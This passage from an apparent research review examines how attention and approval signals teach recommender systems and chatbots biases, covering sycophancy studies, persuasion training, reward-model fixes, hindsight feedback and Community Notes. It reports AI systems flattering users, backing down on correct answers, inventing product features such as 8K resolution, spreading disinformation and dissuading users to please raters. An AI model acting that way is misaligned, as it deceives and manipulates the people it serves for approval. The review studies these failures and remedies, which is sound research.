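In both experiments, the algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured people's own group more. The rankings make the evidence that haste caused this look stronger than it is. By a rough calculation from the reported significance levels, the difference between 1.4 and 3.1 points could be due to chance. In the second experiment, rushed participants favoured their own group slightly less than unrushed ones, yet the algorithm trained on their choices favoured it more. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many choices, so it can reveal a preference too small to detect in the raw data. But averaging doesn't obviously explain why the order reversed, and an algorithm trained on a few thousand choices may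 also pick up accidental patterns.

They also compared two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, which people scroll through quickly, while People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people said they chose more carefully. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see the posts in their feeds. Among posts that people wanted equally, those by friends of the same race ranked 1.19 places higher on average. Friend suggestions showed no detectable same-race advantage, and the data rule out an advantage larger than about 0.19 places. The results were similar among 200 users in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims. Posts from the user's own religious group ranked 1.11 places higher, while friend suggestions from that group ranked about a fifth of a place higher, which was not statistically significant.

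The Facebook results are more precise than the laboratory ones, but they don't isolate haste. The two algorithms rank different things and learn from different signals. People also rated how much they wanted to see each post but only how familiar they were with each suggested friend, so "equally wanted" doesn't mean the same thing in the two comparisons.

One result suggests that haste affects approval signals too. In a smaller group of 104 users, own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts people most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in their feeds, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. Likes and other reactions are mostly approval signals, but they favoured people's own group more than considered ratings did. Part of this gap comes from the feed, because people can react only to posts they see.

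Haste and attention don't always go together. People can show approval by liking a photo without thinking, but they have to think at least a little to write another message to a chatbot, which counts as attention. This is a problem for anyone who defends the hypothesis by saying that haste is simply the reason attention signals teach the biases they do.

Haste doesn't explain flattery very well either. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people discussed a conflict for eight rounds and still gave the affirming chatbot higher ratings. When Twitter users said which tweets they wanted, their answers still favoured their own political side. Choosing more slowly may remove biases that people don't endorse, but the woman with the bakery plan may sincerely believe the praise is correct.

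### Different tasks and audiences, same signal

A model trained on an approval signal can also learn different habits depending on what it has to write. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 (each with about 8 billion parameters), to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories.

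The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The simpler training method taught the model to write messages like the one the majority chose. The other method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the comments. Because the signal in all three tasks was a choice between two messages, it was an approval signal even for the social media posts, although El and Zou call that result engagement.

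After training with text feedback, the models beat their untrained versions in 50.5–55.9% of comparisons for sales pitches, 53.0–54.9% for campaign statements and 52.4–57.5% for social media posts. GPT-4o checked 1,024 new messages from each version for harmful content, and the table gives the percentage it flagged before and after training.

| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
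|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The 188.6% increase in disinformation reported in the abstract comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some of the other increases amount to only a few messages. In the sales task, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13.

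In these examples, the kind of problem depended on the task. A trained model told shoppers that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In the election task, an untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions described the candidate as opposing the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Here approval encouraged hostility towards a third party, as likes on political posts do. El and Zou didn't measure whether any of the messages flattered the reader.

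They also looked for different problems in each task, so most rows of the table can't be compared across tasks. Disinformation is the exception, because they measured it in both elections and social media. Training made Llama's campaign statements less accurate but its social media posts more accurate, even though both tasks used the same kind of signal and the same simulated audience. For Qwen, disinformation rose in both tasks. The effect of approval therefore depended on the combination of task and starting model.

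To test the effect of the audience, El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the average relative change in each problem across both models and both training methods.

| Problem | Audience with life stories | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the product | +29.1% | +18.0% |
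| Populist rhetoric | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | +22.1% | −5.7% |

Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation increased in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. The other three problems depended much more on the audience. El and Zou suggest that populism and exaggerated marketing appeal to most groups, while disinformation and unsafe encouragement may work only on people with particular worldviews or experiences.

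These differences between audiences are uncertain, however. The untrained Qwen model's disinformation rate was 1.7% in one set of social media tests and 2.7% in the other, before any audience had influenced it. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and reported how much the results varied, which measures the check's consistency, but not how much the rates would change if they trained the models again.

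The simulated audience also can't look anything up, so it may reward made-up claims that real readers would catch. El and Zou tested real people's preferences only for Llama's sales pitches. People chose the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. The gain in appeal therefore seems real for that task, but El and Zou did no such check for elections or social media.

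### The model's habits before the feedback

The two models in El and Zou's study started with very different rates of disinformation. Starting models also differ in how readily they agree with users. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models, which had only learned to continue text, already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion. They also found that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. If that is right, ratings can't be the original source of sycophancy.

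Later studies disagreed about where in training sycophancy begins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages, each with a pretrained model and at least one later version, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Some lineages also included the intermediate stages, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then training on preference data.

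The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how firmly a model held its answer and how far the sentence moved it:

$$\text{lead} = \ln p(\text{own answer}) - \ln p(\text{suggested answer}),$$
$$\text{push} = \text{lead without the sentence} - \text{lead with it}.$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the user's opinion pushes it by at least the original answer's lead, measured here as the natural log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of 1.1. Another gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's. A test that counts only changed answers would make the second model look less sycophantic, even though the user's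 opinion moved both by the same amount.

Every pretrained model moved towards the suggested answer. The shift was larger when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons in each lineage on each of four sets of questions. The direction was the same in the pretrained and released models in 196 of the 200 cases. Later training mostly made models firmer, multiplying their leads by about two to twenty.

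Mentioning an answer makes a language model more likely to repeat it, which probably explains much of the effect of a professor's endorsement, rather than deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the endorsement.

The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the researchers replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Models that had been through later training gave way even more often when the user named a wrong alternative, switching to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came before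 the question.

The models already tended to back down after supervised fine-tuning, before they learned from preference data, so preference training isn't the only source of this behaviour. In the Tülu-3 lineage, the fine-tuned model backed down most often, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo-2 lineage, the tendency grew at every stage.

Approval may still influence the earlier stage indirectly. People choose example answers they think are good, and some examples may come from chatbots already trained on human ratings. Yao and colleagues didn't test which part of the training caused the change.

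A model's starting behavior also affects how much later feedback changes it. In the earlier calculations, a slight preference among raters raised agreement far more in a model that already agreed half the time than in one that almost never did. Fine-tuning that makes a model more agreeable can therefore increase the effect of the same ratings.

Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because some measured agreement with a claim in the prompt and others measured backing down in conversation. That difference doesn't explain every conflict. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's opinion tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. Another study that Yao and colleagues cite found that small pretrained models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged.

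The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, questions with known answers and only one challenge, so they can't show whether a pretrained model would praise the woman's bakery plan. But they show that a chatbot's flattery isn't enough evidence that ratings taught it to flatter.

### Whose approval counts

Two systems that both learn from approval can learn different things if the approval comes from different judges. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares what language models do to make an answer popular to what real readers reward. The study collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. It measures "engagement" by the votes an answer received, ranked against other answers to the same question. Votes are approval signals, so the study compares two kinds of judge and does not measure attention.

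The researchers sorted the answers to each question into four levels of popularity and asked models from four families to write an answer aimed at each level. DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote some of these answers, also scored all the real and generated answers on logic (claims, evidence and explanations), affect (emotions and values) and expression (such as framing and memorable phrases). Its scores correlated strongly with human scores on a sample of answers to 100 questions.

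When the models aimed for greater popularity, they added more explicit reasoning. Among real answers, explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes, while affect and expression were more strongly associated with more votes. A program trained to predict the target popularity level of the models' answers ranked those answers almost perfectly (correlation 0.95), but did no better than guessing on real answers (−0.07).

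Language models were also poor at recognising popular answers. Zhang and colleagues asked four models to rank real answers to the same question, and the average correlation between their rankings and readers' votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18. A chatbot trained on a language model's judgements instead of readers' votes would probably learn to explain more and appeal less to emotion, even though both signals express approval.

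Human judges don't all agree with voters either. In a separate test, 100 people compared answers written by a language model with answers written by people and said which they would rather like or endorse. They chose the model's answer in 60.4% of comparisons, although they thought it looked more human in only 6.7%. So people may endorse a well-organised answer in a direct comparison even if votes on a website tend to go to more emotional ones. But the answers differed in many ways besides logic and emotion, so this is not a clean comparison of the two situations.

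The vote results are correlations. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in topic, but early answers and those by famous authors may still attract more votes. The affect score combines anger with empathy, admiration and nostalgia, so it can't show whether these readers reward outrage or warmth, a distinction that matters a great deal for the hypothesis.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

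To compare these explanations, researchers would have to vary the signal and the other conditions independently. One practical version would train chatbots on reactions from consenting adults, with two settings for each of five factors:

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Signal used for training | Attention: reading time, adjusted for the answer's length | Approval: a private rating of the answer |
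| Subject | News about other people | The user's own plans and disputes |
| Time to react | Rushed | Unrushed |
| Who reacts | The person who asked | A stranger who reads the exchange |
| Starting model | Fine-tuned on answers that hold firm when challenged | Fine-tuned on answers that give way |

In every arm, a chatbot would write the answers and people would react in private. This removes two of the usual differences between feeds and chatbots, because a feed selects posts instead of writing them and many reactions to it are public. The countdown in the rushed arms should cover a whole session, as it did in Agan and colleagues' laboratory, because a limit on each answer would also limit the reading time that serves as the attention signal.

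Five factors with two settings each give $2^5 = 32$ combinations. Researchers could test only the 16 that have an even number of factors at their second setting and still estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, if interactions among three or more factors are small. They would need to train several copies of the chatbot for each combination, since two copies can turn out differently even with the same feedback. Three copies per combination would make 48 chatbots.

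Each participant should supply both signals for every answer, but each chatbot should be trained on only one of them. The attention and approval arms would then have the same people, answers and amount of data. Training should also move every chatbot the same distance from its starting model, measured by KL divergence. Otherwise, one signal might seem to produce a stronger bias only because training changed that chatbot more.

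A few extra chatbots should learn from shuffled reactions, where each answer gets the reaction to a different answer. Shuffling removes the information in the feedback but keeps the rest of the procedure. Any change in these chatbots would come from the training itself, as when emoji spread through Meta's characters without being rewarded.

After training, every chatbot should answer the same new questions about both subjects. People who don't know which chatbot wrote an answer would check its facts and score it for inappropriate agreement, unearned praise, negativity, threat and hostility towards others. Measuring all of these for every chatbot avoids the problem in El and Zou's study, where most of the harms were specific to one task. Participants could also rate some answers again a month later, when the woman might know more about whether the advice on her bakery was good.

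The main outcome could be the flattery score minus the alarm score, each in standard deviations. Suppose the averages came out as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Subject during training | Attention signal | Approval signal |
|---|---|---|
| News about other people | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| The user's own plans | +0.3 | +0.5 |

Switching from attention to approval raises the score by 0.2, as the hypothesis predicts. But changing the subject raises it by 0.9, so it would be wrong to claim that the bias depends mainly on the signal. If the signal had a large effect for one subject and the opposite effect for the other, we couldn't say in general which bias a system learns from it.

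The size of each effect depends on the settings the researchers choose. Comparing war reports with wedding plans would make the subject look more important than comparing two kinds of personal advice would. The settings should therefore differ in the way real products do, and the researchers should fix them before seeing any results. Testing the effect of publicity would require another comparison, in which some participants' reactions are visible to friends.

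Simulated users would make the experiment much cheaper, but the researchers would have to decide in advance how those users respond to praise and bad news, which is a large part of what they should be trying to learn. With real people, a chatbot might learn to exploit someone vulnerable, so the researchers should exclude medical questions and crises and stop any version that starts to give dangerous advice.

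Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. El and Zou varied the task, audience, starting model and training method but always used the same kind of signal. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on different signals from Chai's users but didn't analyse how the chosen replies differed. Han and colleagues varied the weight on hearts within a single product. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment. A company that records both kinds of signal could have done so without publishing the results.

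## Can the signals be corrected or combined to avoid both biases?

Developers can try to fix a biased signal before they know what causes the bias. They can correct the reward, ask people for their judgement later, change whose approval counts, or combine signals. But a remedy can replace one bias with another, so it matters what else changed when researchers tested it.

### A penalty for agreeing

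Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. Training would use the reward

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda A(y),$$

where $A(y)$ is 1 if the response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. According to the amplification theorem, ordinary reward training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, the ratio of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing responses to its average among the others. The penalty multiplies the same odds by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. The two factors cancel when

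$$\lambda = \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, where a reward gap of 0.20 raised agreement from 50% to 88%, a penalty of 0.20 returns agreement to 50%. When rewards vary within each group of responses, the right penalty also depends on $\beta$, how strongly training optimizes the reward. In the counterexample in which a few corrections earn very high rewards, the right penalty is about 0.83 at $\beta = 10$ and zero at $\beta = 1$.

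The penalty is minimal in a precise sense. Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, it produces the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained model. To see why, write $a$ for a policy's rate of agreement and $a^*$ for the trained model's rate. The divergence between the two then splits into three parts:

$$a\ln\frac{a}{a^*} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-a^*} \;+\; a\,D_{\text{agree}} \;+\; (1-a)\,D_{\text{correct}}.$$

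The first two terms depend only on the rate of agreement. $D_{\text{agree}}$ and $D_{\text{correct}}$ measure how far the policy changes the relative probabilities among agreeing responses and among corrections. The limit on agreement doesn't require such changes, so the closest policy leaves both at zero and lowers $a$ only as far as the base rate. A fixed penalty does exactly this. If training made one correction twice as likely as another, perhaps because it was clearer, the penalty keeps that ratio.

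The guarantee covers only the increase that training causes. A base policy that agrees with half of its users' mistakes will still do so after training, and Yao and colleagues found that models tend to back down when challenged even before preference training begins. A developer who wanted less agreement than the base policy shows would need a larger penalty.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts, which keeps agreement at the base rate only on average. Suppose that the reward gap is 0.4 for half of the prompts and zero for the rest, and that the base policy agrees 50% of the time on both. With $\beta = 0.1$, a shared penalty of 0.2 leaves agreement at 88% on the first half and 12% on the second. The average is 50%, but the trained policy still agrees with users' false beliefs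 on the first half much more often than the base policy does.

The method also needs a program that can tell when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. An answer can endorse a belief without saying so, for instance by leaving out the facts against it. A chatbot trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Nobody can know in advance whether a bakery will succeed, so the penalty may not apply to the woman's plan.

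Shapira and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, which found that subtracting an agreement score from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. That result supports the general approach, but no one has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### Teaching the reward model to dislike flattery

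Another approach is to change the examples from which the reward model learns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features that reward models might favour too much: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. For example, a sycophantic rewrite praised a user's question about exercise as insightful. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers counted how often a reward model's preference conflicted with the majority's.

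They then looked for pairs in the reward models' training data where neither response had the feature. They added the feature to the response people had rejected, and trained the models to prefer the response people had chosen over the altered one. The table gives the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the human majority.

| Feature | Change after the extra training, in percentage points |
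|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| List formatting | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |
| Average of the five | −6.9 (from 39.4% to 32.5%) |

The method helped with vagueness and jargon but moved the models further from people's preferences on sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models already chose the sycophantic version less often than people did, and the new examples made them choose it even less often.

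Whether that is a failure depends on what the reward model is for. Matching the human majority is a sensible goal for jargon, but people's liking for agreement is the bias a developer would want to remove. A reward model that disagreed with people only when they had fallen for flattery would serve users better, even though it would score worse on this measure. The measure can't distinguish such a model from one that has started to reject deserved agreement. Some of the 3.8-point rise may also be noise, since there were 100 pairs for each feature.

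In the same tests, three commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with a language model can therefore make the problem worse, at least with 2025 models like these.

### Removing agreement from inside the reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to remove biases without retraining. They tested five public reward models, some near the top of the rankings. To measure agreement with the user, they took multiple-choice questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own and added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24–63% of cases.

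A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers, $h$, before it turns them into a score. The researchers averaged these lists over responses that agreed with the user and over responses that disagreed. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that should represent agreement. They then removed the part of each response's list that lies along it:

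$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

This simple fix worked fairly well for length, and it lowered accuracy on a general test of reward models by less than one percentage point. It worked much worse for agreement. The table shows results for BigBench, one of the four question sets. "Misled" means that a wrong suggestion turned a correct preference into a wrong one, and "helped" means that a correct suggestion turned a wrong preference into a right one.

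| Reward model | Misled, before | Misled, after | Helped, before | Helped, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% | 64.6% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% | 30.2% | 65.9% | 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% | 17.7% | 35.9% | 16.0% |

All five models became harder to mislead, but their benefit from correct suggestions fell even more. On a set of mathematics questions, the AllenAI model lost most of that benefit and also became easier to mislead (from 75.6% to 88.7%).

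The method has trouble separating good agreement from bad because the reward models seem to represent them similarly. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two using a model's internal numbers, and it scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The equivalent scores for length were between 0.84 and 1. Suppose the woman says correctly that her town has no bakery, then wrongly that she needs no licence to open one. Removing this direction would lower the reward model's score for agreeing with either statement. More complicated interventions might do better, but the researchers tested only linear ones for this bias.

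Length is also a clear case of one bias replacing another. The oldest of the five models, DeBERTa, favoured long answers. It ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise, and 83.7% of the time when it was nearly three times as long. The developers of the newer models chose their training data to remove this preference, but one of those models penalised length instead. It ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 81.2% of the time when the correct answers were concise, and only 56.2% of the time when they were long.

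### Rating advice after seeing what happened

People may also reward flattery because they have to rate advice before they know how it will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether later feedback helps, using a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products. The shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. A larger language model played the shopper, decided what to buy, and judged which of two such conversations gave better service.

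The simulated shopper judged the service immediately in the ordinary version, but in the hindsight version it first learned from a simulation whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers trained separate chatbots on the two kinds of feedback, with 10,000 comparisons for each shopping or advice task.

The researchers scored the real value of each decision separately from user satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when a £400 product also met the requirement scored 0.8. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the value of the decisions fell. One chatbot learned to claim 8K resolution for products that didn't have it.

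Two hundred people then used the finished chatbots, 100 with each version. They rated the service after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
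| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is strong evidence for the remedy in this setting, because the researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random and the differences are large. The first row is the most worrying for developers because people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they saw the outcome. A launch review based on immediate ratings, like OpenAI's in April 2025, would have shown almost no difference between them.

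The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate for this to work. The program that produces them isn't given the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by raising the shopper's hopes. But a systematic error in the simulator would still distort the feedback. If the simulator predicted success for nearly every small business, a rater giving hindsight feedback would reward the chatbot for encouraging the woman's bakery plan and would feel well informed in doing so.

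Hindsight feedback could also make a chatbot too discouraging. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no further information, so they couldn't tell if they had missed a good product. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot exploited a similar gap when it talked users out of booking. The hindsight chatbot scored 0.43, so it can't have relied mainly on discouraging people, because a chatbot that put everyone off buying would score 0. But a missed opportunity is harder to notice than a bad purchase, and with a bakery the user might never notice it.

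The effect on sycophancy in general was small. On a separate benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight 0.667. Training a chatbot to describe televisions honestly may not teach it much about when to agree with people. In some of the conversations where flattery does the most harm, such as one about a quarrel between sisters, no later event settles who was right.

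### Approval from both sides

Likes on political posts reward hostility partly because they come from people on the same side. A platform could instead count approval only when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other. X does this for Community Notes, the short corrections that users write for misleading posts. It displays a note only if users with different views rate it helpful.

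The algorithm estimates raters' positions from their past ratings. Leaving out some terms, it models a rating as

$$\text{rating} \approx i + f x,$$

where $x$ is the rater's position, $f$ is how much the note appeals to one side, and $i$ is the appeal that remains once the algorithm has accounted for sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $x$ is 1 on the left and −1 on the right. If 90% of raters on the left and 10% on the right find a note helpful, then $f = 0.4$ and $i = 0.5$. If 70% on each side find another note helpful, then $f = 0$ and $i = 0.7$. When four-fifths of the raters are on the left, the partisan note wins a simple count by 74% to 70%, but the algorithm ranks the other note higher.

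*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 that had a proposed note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with posts that had spread similarly but never received a note.

| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
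|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The figures in the second column are smaller because most of the activity had happened before the note arrived. This isn't a randomised experiment, but when the researchers repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect in that hour, which makes the comparison more credible. Other estimates conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one study that found a 61% fall in the spread of misleading posts and another analysis by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement.

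Notes may also provoke anger. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that notes lead users to post angrier and more disgusted replies to misleading posts. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes reduced the number of replies on average, but notes that arrived after about two days were followed by 27% more new replies than expected. A feed ranker that weights replies heavily could then promote a post because it angered people, even as its likes fell.

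X uses cross-group approval only to decide which notes appear, and still ranks posts by other signals. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested it as a way to rank posts. They assigned 9,386 American volunteers to their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to one of five new ranking methods, which a browser extension applied for up to six months around the 2024 election. One method, Diverse Approval, replaced political and social posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.

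Taken together, the five methods reduced hostility towards the other party very slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X but less time on Facebook and Reddit, and they reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

Stray and colleagues found a statistically significant reduction for two of the methods on their own: one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and one that added news from reliable sources. They didn't find one for Diverse Approval, but with about 1,400 people using each method, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Diverse Approval also used a language model's guesses instead of real people's approval, and Zhang and colleagues found that language models predict readers' votes badly. Cross-group approval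 from real users may therefore work better than this result suggests.

The method could apply to a chatbot's answers about disputes. An answer that both the woman and her sister approved of would be unlikely to call either of them toxic. But no opposing group has a stake in the woman's bakery plan, and asking two groups can't remove a bias they share. If Republicans and Democrats both enjoy praise, an algorithm that selects answers both groups like will select praise.

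### Adding attention and approval together

Since attention and approval sometimes reward different things, a company might hope that adding them would cancel the biases of both. Suppose that a share $w$ of the reward comes from an attention signal and the rest from an approval signal. If a feature raises the first by $g_1$ and the second by $g_2$, it raises the combined reward by

$$g = w\,g_1 + (1-w)\,g_2.$$

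With positive weights, this can be zero only if $g_1$ and $g_2$ have opposite signs, or if neither signal responds to the feature. The table gives worked examples for three features of a chatbot's answers, using invented gaps, $w = 1/3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Each feature appears in half the answers before training.

| Feature | Attention gap | Approval gap | Combined gap | After training on attention | After training on approval | After training on both |
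|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startling claim | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 88% | 27% | 50% |
| Follow-up question | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.03 | 95% | 27% | 58% |
| Warm tone | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.23 | 73% | 95% | 91% |

The mixture works for startling claims. Epstein and colleagues found gaps in these directions for sensational headlines. The mixture works less well for follow-up questions, because their gaps have a different ratio. Attention would need a weight of 1/4 to bring their combined gap to zero, and startling claims would then become less common than they were at the start. With two signals, the developer can choose only one ratio, and so can generally cancel only one bias exactly.

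Warmth becomes much more common whichever signal the developer uses, and combining the signals with positive weights can't prevent it. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot more cheerful, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial found the warmer versions more engaging. Flattery may follow the same pattern, since it raised both people's ratings and their stated willingness to return. Attacks on the reader's opponents may also follow it in political feeds, since they remained when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by survey answers.

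With these gaps, a developer could cancel the effect on warmth by setting the reward to approval minus three times attention. But good answers hold people's attention too. If a useful explanation raised each signal by 0.2, this reward would lower its score by 0.4, and the chatbot would learn to be less useful. Requiring an answer to do well on both signals, instead of adding them, wouldn't help either, because a warm answer has an advantage on both.

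Even when the combined gap averages zero, hard optimisation can favour startling claims if a few of them score extremely well, for the same reason as in Shapira and colleagues' counterexample.

Irvine and colleagues came closest to a live trial of a mixture when they tested a combined reward model on the Chai app. They didn't examine which habits it favoured, so the test can't show whether any biases cancelled.

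A developer needs a third signal to cancel a bias that attention and approval share. The agreement penalty is one such signal, but it lowers the score of every answer the detector flags. A hindsight rating could be more selective. It would lower the score of warm praise that led the woman into a bad lease, but not the score of an equally warm answer that told her the rent was too high.
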